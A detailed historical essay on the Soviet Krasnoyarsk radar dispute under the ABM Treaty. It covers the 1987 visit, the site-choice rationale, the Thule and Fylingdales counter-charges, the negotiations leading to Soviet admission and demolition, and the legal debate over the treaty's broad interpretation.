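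Soviet designers still had good reasons to choose long waves for early warning. The elements of a phased array usually stand about half a wavelength apart, so a receiving face 80 metres square needs about 6,400 elements with 2-metre waves, but more than 2.5 million with 10-centimetre waves. Long waves therefore made a large, sensitive antenna affordable. A warning radar can also tolerate errors of several kilometres, since its operators need to know that an attack is coming, roughly how large it is and where it is heading.

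### Four hours at the site

In September 1987 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior Kremlin officials let a group of Americans inside the radar, where no Westerner had been before. The group included three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, and four congressional staff members, among them Anthony Battista, an electronics expert with the House Armed Services Committee. It also included a seismologist from the University of Colorado and Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group whose contacts with Soviet scientists had led to the trip.

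The American visitors spent four hours at the site and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They brought home about 1,000 photographs, more than two hours of videotape and samples of the concrete. The workmanship was so bad that Downey thought American authorities would have condemned the building. The visitors judged the radar to be at least two years from completion.

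More usefully, they found no sign that the builders had hardened it against a nuclear explosion. The walls lacked the reinforced concrete they would have expected in a hardened building, most floors had windows, and the radar was to draw its electricity from outside. These details help distinguish the two military purposes because an early-warning radar is mostly needed before the first warhead lands, while a battle-management radar must keep working as nuclear weapons explode around and above it. A battle-management radar therefore needs thick walls, protection against the electrical surge from the explosions and preferably its own generators. The Soviet Union could have added generators later, but hardening a building of that size after finishing it would have been very difficult.

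The visitors concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be useful for missile defence and that it did not violate the treaty "at this time". Charles Redman, the State Department spokesman, replied that their findings did not change the American position and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. He warned against drawing conclusions from one visit, made just before the two countries' foreign ministers met, though he called the visit "a small but welcome step".

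The visitors' judgement of the radar's military value was stronger than their legal argument. Article VI forbade each side to "deploy" early-warning radars inland. One can argue that an unfinished radar is not yet deployed, but then the other side could not object until the radar was switched on, and by that time it would have lost the years of warning that the radar rules were meant to preserve. The radar's thin walls made it less likely that it was built for battle management, but they did not help the Soviet case, because an inland early-warning radar was illegal whether or not its walls were thin.

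*Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial written after the visit, suggested that the tour might have been a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. Few Soviet officials would discuss the radar privately, and those who did called it an embarrassment.

### Why the Soviet Union built it there

After the Cold War, two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, gave a fuller explanation of the decision in their book *The Big Five* (1995). Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, summarised and quoted their account in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

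Soviet planners wanted to cover the north-eastern approach and considered a site at Norilsk, in the far north, which the treaty allowed. The weather there would have made construction very hard, and the area lacked the necessary infrastructure. Building near Krasnoyarsk was far easier. After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff swayed the decision in favour of Krasnoyarsk, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". According to Savel'yev and Detinov, nobody imagined how much political trouble would follow.

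These recollections date from after the event, and saving money is a less damaging explanation than preparing a forbidden defence. But anyone who gives it also admits that the leadership knew of a legal site and chose an illegal one. Other evidence supports the explanation. Podvig dates the decision to a September 1979 plan for a series of new warning radars, and thinks the government hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying this one as a space-surveillance radar. The 1987 newspaper editorial said that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally. An American official had made much the same guess in March 1985, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that the Soviet Union could have built on the periphery "at somewhat higher cost". He correctly concluded that the treaty had low priority in Moscow.

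Russia chose the same district for a new early-warning radar after the treaty had ended. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) places it about 60 kilometres from the old site. The treaty no longer prevented planners from choosing an inland site for convenience. Their choice doesn't prove what Ustinov intended in 1979, but it shows that the area is a reasonable place for an early-warning radar when the law allows one.

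### Illegal, but how dangerous?

By the late 1980s hardly anyone in Washington doubted that the radar was illegal. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling it "a clear violation", as Reagan reminded Congress in a message held by the Reagan Library. Krepon lists prominent supporters of arms control who agreed, including Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator. In Moscow, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who dealt with arms control, had reached the same view before the congressional visit. He wrote in an internal note of 24 December that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced the interior (Katayev, 1986). The Soviet government publicly admitted the violation only in 1989, after long bargaining that also involved American radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

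The best legal defence was that the Soviet explanation was partly true. Podvig says the radar would certainly have tracked satellites, because Soviet planners meant all the warning radars to share that work. But Statement F exempted space-tracking radars only from its own limit on power and size, not from the separate rule in Article VI on where early-warning radars could stand. Any large warning radar can track some satellites, so that rule would have meant very little if tracking them had been enough to escape it.

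It was harder to judge whether the radar was dangerous, but the Reagan administration had a serious argument that it was. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst of Soviet strategic forces, told Congress in 1985 that the Abalakovo radar could pass its tracking data to other radars, which would then direct the interceptors. Even a rough track would show a smaller, more precise radar where to look. Gershwin added that this did not necessarily mean Moscow intended to build a national defence. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, went further and said that such radars "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported both men's views.

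Perle was applying the drafters' own idea of lead time. With the big radars already built, the Soviet Union could add interceptors and quickly assembled radars such as the Flat Twin with little warning. According to Podvig's history, Soviet planners had also intended from the early 1970s to integrate their warning radars fully with the Moscow missile defence, which supports Perle's argument.

Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, gave the main objection in written answers to Congress. He said such radars are large, fixed, easy to attack and vulnerable to blackout, so it would always be doubtful whether a defence that relied on a few of them was "worth having". His analysts disagreed about how suitable the Krasnoyarsk radar was. Perle's side could answer that the Soviet Union had built the Moscow battle-management radars even though they were also large, fixed targets.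 A defence might also face only a weakened retaliation, with few warheads to spare for radars. But a single submarine-launched warhead could destroy the unhardened building, and blackout could blind the radar without a direct hit.

A second objection seems stronger. If Pechora-class radars were the basis of a national defence, most of them were still legal, because the Soviet Union was building them on its borders. The only danger Abalakovo added was its coverage of the north-east and a longer view of warheads falling on the interior. The Soviet Union also had no interceptors outside the Moscow area and the test ranges, and American analysts had not found the network of smaller radars that a defence of Siberia would need.

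The administration's conduct suggests that it was not greatly alarmed. In 1985 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US arms control agency, said that "our security has not yet suffered because of Soviet noncompliance". The Pentagon had not asked for extra money for decoys or manoeuvring warheads, the obvious ways to get past a new Soviet defence. But Adelman said "yet", and the same officials thought the Abalakovo radar might matter more once it was working. Even so, the evidence fits an early-warning radar in a place the treaty forbade much better than it fits the hub of a missile defence.

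The most worrying thing about the radar may have been how long American satellites missed it. When photo-interpreters first saw the site, in a sparsely populated part of central Siberia, they judged that work had been under way for two to two and a half years, and they expected the exterior to be complete by 1986. Cloud and long winter nights had delayed the discovery. The United States therefore lost about half the notice that the construction of the buildings should have given it. It still had time, because fitting out the radar was slow and Soviet crews never finished it.

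Washington also had good reason to insist on the rule even if this radar was harmless. If it had accepted an inland warning radar because of its long wavelength and windowed building, it would have had to judge the next one by its design too, and that one might have had a shorter wavelength and thicker walls.

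## Six years of bargaining over Krasnoyarsk, Thule and Fylingdales

The United States first complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar in the autumn 1983 session of the SCC, according to the FAS chronology. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions in September 1989. In the six years between, Soviet officials denied the violation, tried to trade the radar for two American ones, stopped building it, offered to strip out its equipment and offered to turn it into an international space centre. American officials refused each offer and kept asking the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar.

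Soviet representatives in the SCC insisted that the radar was for space tracking, but they also suggested a definition of the national "periphery" wide enough to include Krasnoyarsk, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). The second argument weakened the first, since a space-tracking radar could be built anywhere and didn't need a wider definition. The paper's account draws on an interview with Viktor Koltunov, a former Russian representative in the SCC, who recalled that the Soviet side eventually had to concede there that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space.

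The Soviet Union had somewhat more success accusing the United States. In July 1983, the month American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US Air Force hired Raytheon to build a large phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland. Soon after the first American complaint, Soviet representatives raised Thule and a similar plan for Fylingdales in northern England. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Thule and gave up its plans for Fylingdales. The United States refused. It would have given up two early-warning radars in return for a halt that left the Soviet buildings standing.

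### Were the American radars legal?

When the two countries signed the treaty in 1972, the United States already had early-warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales. These radars used fixed parabolic antennas and rotating dishes, and the treaty allowed the United States to keep them. The new Thule radar was a phased array with two faces that together covered 240 degrees. Raytheon built it on an existing but unused radar platform, and it began operating in mid-1987. The new Fylingdales radar had three faces, which covered every direction, and it needed a new building near the old ones. Construction there began in mid-1989.

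Article VI forbade each side "to deploy in the future" any early-warning radar except on the periphery of "its national territory" and facing outward. Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, are not on the periphery of the United States in any ordinary sense. American officials answered that they were modernising sites the treaty had accepted. No article expressly restricted the modernisation of early-warning radars. For ABM radars, the SCC had reportedly agreed in a secret text that a country could modernise a site by replacing an old radar with a new one. There was also a practical argument that accurate warning made both countries safer.

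The Soviets replied that a phased array was a different technology, subject to special limits under Agreed Statement F. The Aspen Strategy Group, an American panel co-chaired by Brent Scowcroft, largely agreed in 1986. It thought the treaty gave no "strong legal base" for the replacements, and compared them to replacing a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one, which nobody would have accepted as modernisation.

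Earlier American conduct also helped the Soviet case. In April 1980 the Air Force told Congress that it had decided against phased arrays at Thule and Fylingdales, partly because of "potential ABM Treaty conflicts". The Reagan administration later claimed that the Carter administration had approved the radars as legal. William Perry, the Pentagon official responsible for treaty compliance under Carter, said he had never done so.

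The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about whether the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales violated it. Gerard Smith, Raymond Garthoff (the delegation's executive secretary) and John Rhinelander (its legal adviser) thought both probably did. Sidney Graybeal, another delegate, strongly defended both. In 1987 Rhinelander scored the radars from 0 (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest possible violation), giving Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70. Fylingdales may have scored higher because its new building and all-round view made it harder to describe the radar as an improved version of the old one.

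The Soviet side had the better argument on the treaty's wording. Thule and Fylingdales probably breached it, because it is hard to deny that a new kind of radar in a new building is a new deployment. The American position was stronger on the purpose of the rule, which was to keep such radars out of the interior, since a radar in Greenland or England is further from American cities than a legal one on the American coast. Krasnoyarsk was the more serious case because it broke the rule and also defeated some of its purpose.

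Podvig and Woolf judge that the Soviet counter-charge had "some technical merit", but Moscow never managed to use it to cancel the American complaint. By 1988 the Thule radar was working and the Krasnoyarsk radar was an empty shell, so the United States would have given up much more than the Soviet Union in a straight swap. In February 1990, when Moscow was asking only for inspections, Washington agreed to let Soviet experts visit Thule and Fylingdales.

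### What Soviet leaders were ready to concede

The Soviet position began to shift in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that members of the congressional group that toured the radar in September thought Moscow might give it up in exchange for limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On 23 October Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop construction for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*).

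Four weeks later, on 21 November 1987, six senior Soviet officials signed a confidential memorandum setting out their options, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov. Moscow had already proposed mothballing all three disputed radars and dropping the complaints about them. The officials now suggested extending the construction freeze beyond a year if the United States took similar measures in Britain and agreed to talks about its radars. As a "measure of last resort", they would remove the equipment from Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up for ten years their right to withdraw from the treaty.

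So senior Soviet officials were already prepared to give up the radar as a working installation in exchange for a ten-year ban on withdrawing from the treaty. An American president would have had to leave the treaty to deploy a national missile defence, and the ban would have delayed that until late 1997. Giving up an unfinished radar was a small concession for that delay.

The officials did not admit a violation, even in private. They put the word "violation" in quotation marks and complained that the Americans had rejected Soviet explanations. But eleven months earlier, the party official Katayev had accepted in his internal note that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke Article VI. He also recorded that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans it was for space tracking.

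### The threat of a material breach

By the summer of 1988 the Reagan administration was considering whether to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach" of the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty, or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". When one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

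American officials chose their words with this test in mind. In its statement of 31 August 1988, the United States called the treaty's radar restrictions "essential provisions" and reserved the right to take "appropriate and proportionate responses". It could already leave the treaty under Article XV by giving notice. Declaring a material breach would also have let it blame the Soviet Union for the treaty's end, or suspend only certain articles, such as those limiting SDI tests, and keep the rest.

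Reagan's advisers disagreed about this at a White House meeting in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a declaration. They argued that the United States did not want to start any project the treaty banned, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed. The Pentagon's civilian leadership, the CIA, the arms control agency and White House chief of staff Howard Baker favoured a declaration. They said that as long as the buildings at Krasnoyarsk stood, Soviet crews could quickly fit them out, and that Moscow should not benefit from breaking the rules.

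Reagan compromised. He made Krasnoyarsk the main subject of the coming treaty review and told the Pentagon to study possible responses by 1 November, a week before the presidential election. He left office without declaring a material breach.

The opponents of declaring a material breach had the stronger case. If the United States had ended the treaty over one unfinished radar, it would have removed the legal limits on every other Soviet radar and interceptor, and Moscow would have had no further reason to take down the one at Krasnoyarsk. The threat to end the treaty was useful only while Washington held it in reserve, and declaring a breach without acting on it would have made the threat look empty.

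### The offers of 1988

On 19 July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control official, told reporters that Moscow would dismantle the radar if the United States observed the treaty for another nine or ten years. He did not mention Thule or Fylingdales. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that the threat of being declared in breach had prompted Moscow's offer. That may explain the timing, but the six Soviet officials had set out the same terms as a last-resort position eight months earlier.

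Three days later the Soviet news agency Tass announced that a translator had left out the words "the equipment of" from Karpov's offer to dismantle the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S* (1988). The correction was probably genuine, despite looking like a retreat, because the 1987 memorandum had also offered only the equipment.

The missing words mattered because the time needed to build a radar gave the United States warning. Work at Krasnoyarsk had begun around 1981 and in 1987 was still at least two years from completion, so a new radar took about eight years. If Soviet crews removed the equipment but left the buildings, they might restore the radar in two or three years, and the United States would lose most of that warning.

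The review conference opened in Geneva on 24 August. William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, led the American delegation. His instructions, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, were to demand the demolition of both radar buildings and the "explosive destruction of their foundations". He was to state the American position without negotiating over it.

Most of the bargaining took place over lunch. Burns telephoned Washington after each session, and Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff wrote up the calls in messages that the State Department's *Editorial Note* later collected. On the first day Karpov told Burns that the Soviet government recognised the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to narrow its beam with electronic or physical baffles so that it could only track objects in space, and to let Americans inspect the result. When Burns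 showed no interest, Karpov said the Soviet Union might have to destroy the radar, and would then expect a joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty. At another lunch he asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way.

By 30 August Karpov was more cautious. He said he had no authority to agree to destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. Linhard decided that Burns should "just say no!" because joint operation would not restore the lead time. This account comes from American notes of private talks, and Karpov may have exaggerated the opposition at home to get better terms. But Moscow's behaviour over the following months is consistent with a divided leadership.

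A joint statement would also have been awkward for Washington. Reagan hoped to replace mutual vulnerability with missile defences, and Burns's instructions forbade any language suggesting that the treaty was working effectively. The conference ended on 31 August without a joint statement.

In September the two sides came closer. Gorbachev, speaking in the city of Krasnoyarsk, publicly offered to hand the radar to an international space agency, but Washington rejected the offer. In private, Shevardnadze proposed to Shultz that experts list everything at the site and dismantle whatever was incompatible with the treaty. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, written for Shultz by his advisers Nitze and Timbie, set out two tests for such a list. The site must keep no early-warning capability, and building a forbidden radar there must again take as long as the negotiators had expected in 1972.

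Under these tests, the two antennas and the buildings that held them had to be removed, but the power supply and various support structures might stay. Nitze and Timbie were also willing to accept a joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty, provided the statement made no new commitment to the treaty. Their position was a little softer than the August instructions, and their list did not mention blowing up the foundations.

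No agreement followed. In October the Soviet government transferred the radar to the Academy of Sciences as an international research centre and offered to discuss altering or dismantling parts of it. It also repeated its request for measures at Thule and Fylingdales, which Karpov had left out in July. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). A research centre would have let Moscow give up the radar's military role without admitting a violation. But the buildings would have remained, and the Academy could have returned them to the army.

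### Agreement, admission and demolition

In May 1989 Soviet officials reportedly offered to dismantle the whole radar if Washington accepted the narrow interpretation of the treaty, which would have restricted SDI tests. The new administration of George H. W. Bush refused to link the two. In September Gorbachev dropped the condition in a letter to Bush, and Shevardnadze confirmed the decision to Secretary of State James Baker at a meeting in Wyoming.

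On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was "an open violation" of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memorandum. The signature shows that he knew the dispute well by then, but not that he privately accepted the American view. Katayev's note is stronger evidence that the truth was available inside the government long before the speech.

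Demolition started slowly. A large crane had reportedly reached the site by February 1990, but the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that American officials saw no evidence of dismantling until late May. Some Soviet citizens thought the work wasteful. In a letter to the press, one construction engineer called the demolition a crime and suggested settling people from the Chernobyl area at the site instead.

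It is unclear when the demolition ended, or whether crews ever finished it. In June 1992 the Russian government announced that the military had suspended work on dismantling the transmitter and receiver buildings, and it ordered what remained to be converted into a furniture factory. A translation of the announcement appears in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government collection of foreign news reports. Russia offered to let Americans visit the site at their own expense.

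Nitze and Timbie had said these buildings must go, so by their standard the job may have been incomplete. That probably mattered much less by 1992. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and in the same week Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to explore a shared defence against missile attack.

### Why Moscow gave way

Washington's strongest leverage came from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries were negotiating to cut their long-range missiles and bombers. From August 1988 the United States said publicly that it could not conclude START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. American officials also reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve the treaty. Podvig and Woolf believe this influenced the Soviet leadership because nuclear disarmament was an important part of its programme.

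But Moscow had some reason to doubt the threat. The radar was still standing when the United States signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and when that treaty entered into force the following June. The Soviet Union had also been holding up START itself, refusing to sign until the two sides agreed on what the ABM Treaty allowed. It dropped that demand in September 1989, the same month it gave up the radar. Gorbachev seems to have decided to clear several obstacles to START at once, including the radar.

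Votes in Congress made the American threat more believable. Both houses had condemned the radar almost unanimously, and START would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Moscow therefore could not expect that Democrats who opposed SDI would excuse the radar, or that a new president could easily ignore it. In its February 1990 compliance report, the Bush administration called the votes "of immeasurable value" in persuading the Soviet Union. That praise was probably deserved, although an administration has reason to flatter Congress.

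Gorbachev also had his own reasons to want to get rid of the radar. He had inherited it from earlier leaders, and it undermined his campaign against SDI. That campaign relied on the ABM Treaty, so the Reagan administration could easily reply by accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Shevardnadze acknowledged in his speech that the Soviet Union had spent years defending the treaty while building a radar that violated it. By 1989 construction had been stopped for two years, so the military had less to lose.

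The most likely explanation for the reversal is that START gave Gorbachev, who already wanted arms cuts, a reason to overrule the officials who wanted to keep the radar. American pressure alone doesn't explain it, because earlier Soviet leaders faced the same complaint from 1983 and offered nothing, while the first proposed trade came seven months after Gorbachev took power. His own goals don't fully explain it either, since he spent another four years trying to get something in return. It also helped that the evidence was clear and both governments knew which building they were arguing about. Podvig and Woolf contrast this with the later dispute over a Russian cruise missile under the INF Treaty, in which the two sides never agreed on the facts and the treaty collapsed.

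Washington might have settled sooner if it had accepted a partial dismantling, and Podvig and Woolf concede that its demands may have been too harsh. They still think its firmness probably protected the ABM Treaty and helped the INF Treaty and START through the Senate. Washington could wait so long because the radar was far from finished. Soviet crews kept building it for four of the six years, and if they had completed it, the United States would have been bargaining over a working radar after losing most of its warning time.

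## The broad interpretation: did the ban cover weapons invented after 1972?

In May 1989 Soviet officials offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if Washington accepted the narrow interpretation of the treaty, which American officials had used until October 1985. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of missile defences based on new physical concepts, and prohibited only their deployment.

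The change mattered because SDI included designs for lasers, particle beams and sensors in orbit. Under the narrow interpretation, American engineers could study such weapons in a laboratory, but only the broad interpretation allowed them to test one in space. The main legal author of the broad interpretation was Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who set it out in testimony to Congress, several government studies and a 1986 article in the Harvard Law Review. Abram Chayes, a Harvard professor who had once held Sofaer's post, and Antonia Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, replied in the same volume that the treaty's text and the two governments' later conduct both supported the narrow interpretation.

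### The operative words

Article II describes an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which the article then calls components. In Article V, each side undertakes "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based".

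The stated aim of Agreed Statement D is "to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" beyond what Article III permits. It addresses ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future", with "components capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. If they were created, "specific limitations on such systems and their components" would be subject to discussion in the SCC and "agreement in accordance with Article XIV", the article on amendments.

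Under the narrow interpretation, an ABM system is any system that defends against strategic ballistic missiles, so Article V bans anti-missile lasers in orbit. Under the broad interpretation, an ABM system is a combination of interceptors, launchers and radars of the kinds that existed in 1972. Article V therefore doesn't apply to lasers, and the only provision that restricts them is Statement D, which mentions deployment but not development or testing.

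| Activity | Narrow interpretation | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on any laser | Permitted | Permitted |
| Developing and testing a fixed, land-based ABM laser | Permitted at agreed test ranges | Permitted anywhere |
| Deploying that laser | Banned without an amendment | Banned without an amendment |
| Developing and testing an ABM laser in orbit | Banned | Permitted |
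| Deploying that laser | Banned | Banned without an amendment |

Under the Vienna Convention, a lawyer starts with the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties' later statements and actions also count if they show agreement on the meaning. The drafting history can confirm a conclusion, but it decides the matter only if the other evidence leaves the meaning obscure or leads to an absurd result.

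Sofaer put most of his effort into the drafting history. In early February 1987, sixteen months after McFarlane's announcement, he told the National Security Council staff in his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that he had not finished studying later conduct. He thought the remaining research and talks with Congress would take about six months, and advised finishing them before the President made a final judgment. Secretary of State George Shultz had called the broad interpretation "fully justified" in October 1985, before Sofaer had examined the evidence from later conduct.

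### Does Article II give examples or a complete list?

Sofaer's first premise was that Article II limits the term "ABM system" to the types of hardware that existed in 1972. Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989), which disputes Sofaer's law review article, quotes its definition of an ABM system as one that "serves the functions described and that consists of the type of components" then in existence. Sofaer added that the treaty consistently uses the term in contexts that point to such hardware. *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Holmes and Weinrod (1987), argued that the drafters could easily have said that the three components listed in Article II were only examples.

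In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Senator Mitch McConnell (1987) published findings by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who drew another argument from Article V. The article's second paragraph bans launchers that reload rapidly but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. The staff inferred that the drafters had only rockets in mind.

The law professor Leon Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, objected that Sofaer's reading requires Article II to describe a system that counters missiles *and* currently consists of three things, but the text contains no such "and". Harbour argued similarly that, in English, a comma followed by a participle adds information about a thing without narrowing the class it belongs to. She conceded that this might be a very fine point. The Russian text was equally authoritative, so a rule about English commas cannot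 settle what both governments agreed.

John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, relied instead on the word "currently". He argued that "consisting of" would have been enough if the drafters had wanted a closed list, so they most likely added "currently" to allow for change. Irish was not persuaded, because "including" would have been a clearer way to do that. But the drafters also did not write "any current system", which would have supported Sofaer's reading. Irish concluded that the phrase was ambiguous. He still thought that an unbiased reader of the treaty's articles would probably favour the narrow interpretation, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly succeed if it ignored new technology.

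Statement D gives a stronger reason to read Article II broadly, as Harbour pointed out. It calls defences based on other physical principles "ABM systems" and their parts "components". If those terms covered only the hardware of 1972, an ABM system based on other physical principles would be a contradiction. Sofaer could reply that a term may change its meaning within a document, and Harbour accepted that some passages refer only to 1972 hardware. But those passages, such as the ban on rapid reloading, name launchers, interceptors or radars, while the ban on mobile systems uses the general term "ABM systems".

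### What was Statement D for?

Sofaer's second premise was that the narrow interpretation makes Statement D redundant. Article III forbids each side to deploy any ABM system except for certain launchers, interceptors and radars in the permitted area. If "ABM system" included lasers, Article III already banned their deployment. Lawyers generally try to give every provision some effect, and the broad interpretation gives Statement D an obvious one as the treaty's separate rule for new technologies.

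Holmes and Weinrod added that five provisions, including Statement D, restrict only deployment, and that the drafters said so where they wanted to stop development and testing as well. Statement D also refers to systems being "created". Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and was now a senior adviser to Reagan, wrote to McFarlane the day after the television interview. According to Nitze's *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, both governments agreed that creating a system could include developing and testing it. The argument was that the treaty would not refer to the future creation of new systems if it forbade anyone to create them.

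The treaty forbade only some weapons invented after 1972. Each side could develop and test fixed, land-based systems at its test ranges, whatever the technology. Either side could therefore lawfully develop a new kind of fixed system, and the governments would then have to decide whether to allow its deployment. The natural reading of Statement D is that it covers this situation, because it refers to Article III, which deals with fixed sites. Soviet negotiators made the same argument in later talks, saying in an exchange published by the State Department that Statement D banned deployment and "cannot authorize the creation of prohibited components".

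The Russian text makes this clearer. Article V uses "develop" in English but *sozdavat*, "to create", in Russian, as a translator noted in the CIA's *Osolapov Rejects Reagan Offer to Share SDI*. A Russian reader would therefore see that Article V forbids creating space-based ABM systems, and would be unlikely to read "created" in a supplementary statement as permission.

Statement D also independently limited only devices that could substitute for a component, which left adjuncts unrestricted, and sent disputes about new systems to the SCC. The remaining overlap arose because the negotiators settled Statement D in early 1972, before they agreed on the final wording of Article III in late April. At that point, the ban on deploying fixed lasers did not appear anywhere else.

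The word "obligation" in Statement D counts heavily against Sofaer. The statement refers to an obligation under Article III, then explains how the parties will fulfil it if new technologies appear. This makes little sense unless Article III already applied to new technologies. When Reagan's advisers met on 11 October 1985 to discuss the reinterpretation, the slides for the National Security Policy Group (1985) quoted Statement D with "objective" in place of "obligation". This was probably a typing mistake, but it weakened a phrase that was central to the case against Sofaer.

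The treaty's purpose also favours the narrow interpretation. The ban on mobile systems guarded against breakout, but the broad interpretation would have let a country test any number of lasers in any orbit. A laser that has passed its tests in orbit is already where it would be used in a war, so the other side might get almost no warning of a breakout.

McConnell's staff findings answered with a principle of international law: in case of doubt, a treaty should restrict a state's sovereignty as little as possible, especially its right of self-defence. That principle has little force here because the ABM Treaty was an agreement to give up a means of self-defence, and resolving every doubt in favour of defences would defeat it.

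Rhinelander also thought the broad interpretation implied an absurd bargain. Irish reports him testifying that the Soviet Union's strength in 1972 was producing existing defences in large numbers, while the United States' was inventing new ones. Moscow would therefore have accepted permanent limits on the defences it was good at producing and left the United States free to develop new ones. This argument is suggestive, but the Soviet Union had its own laser programmes, and the broad interpretation would have freed those too.

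### What the two governments said after 1972

There is little dispute that the United States followed the narrow interpretation before October 1985. Nitze told McFarlane that statements to Congress and the allies "up until your television appearance yesterday" had applied Article V to new technologies. The annual Arms Control Impact Statements, which the President sent to Congress after interagency review, took the same position for every fiscal year from 1979 to 1985. The fiscal 1985 statement applied the ban on space-based systems to "directed-energy technologies (or any other technology)". Sofaer himself accepted that the United States had followed the narrow interpretation in its dealings with Moscow from 1973 to 1985.

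There is less evidence of the Soviet view. In 1976, during US–Soviet talks on limiting multiple-warhead missiles, the American negotiator Ralph Earle suggested using the word "currently", as in the ABM Treaty, so that a definition would cover future designs. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet negotiator, replied that the word suited the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration" but was out of place in an agreement that would expire. His answer makes sense only if he thought that "currently" extended the ABM Treaty to later technologies.

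After Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, Soviet officials became more explicit. In April, General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff said that Article V banned space-based defences using lasers, microwaves and beam weapons. Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet commissioner, reportedly took the same position in the SCC in early 1985. On 4 June 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in *Pravda* that the treaty applied to any system intended to counter strategic missiles, as Article II defined it. He named lasers and beam weapons, and said that Article V forbade creating and testing such systems in space.

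Akhromeyev was answering an argument that some Americans had already made. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) appeared on 4 April, six months before McFarlane's interview. It called the treaty's text ambiguous about new technologies but acknowledged that some remarks by American officials supported "a more restrictive view".

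Defenders of the broad interpretation discounted the Soviet statements. According to McConnell's staff findings, Moscow began pressing the narrow view only in March 1985, to cripple SDI. Sofaer put the date even later, after the American announcement in October. Chervov's interview and Akhromeyev's article show that both dates are wrong. But it was fair to suspect a motive, since after March 1983 the Soviet government had reason to want a reading that would restrict SDI. The 1976 exchange is better evidence because Karpov had nothing obvious to gain from his remark, though the exchange was short and concerned the drafting of a different agreement.

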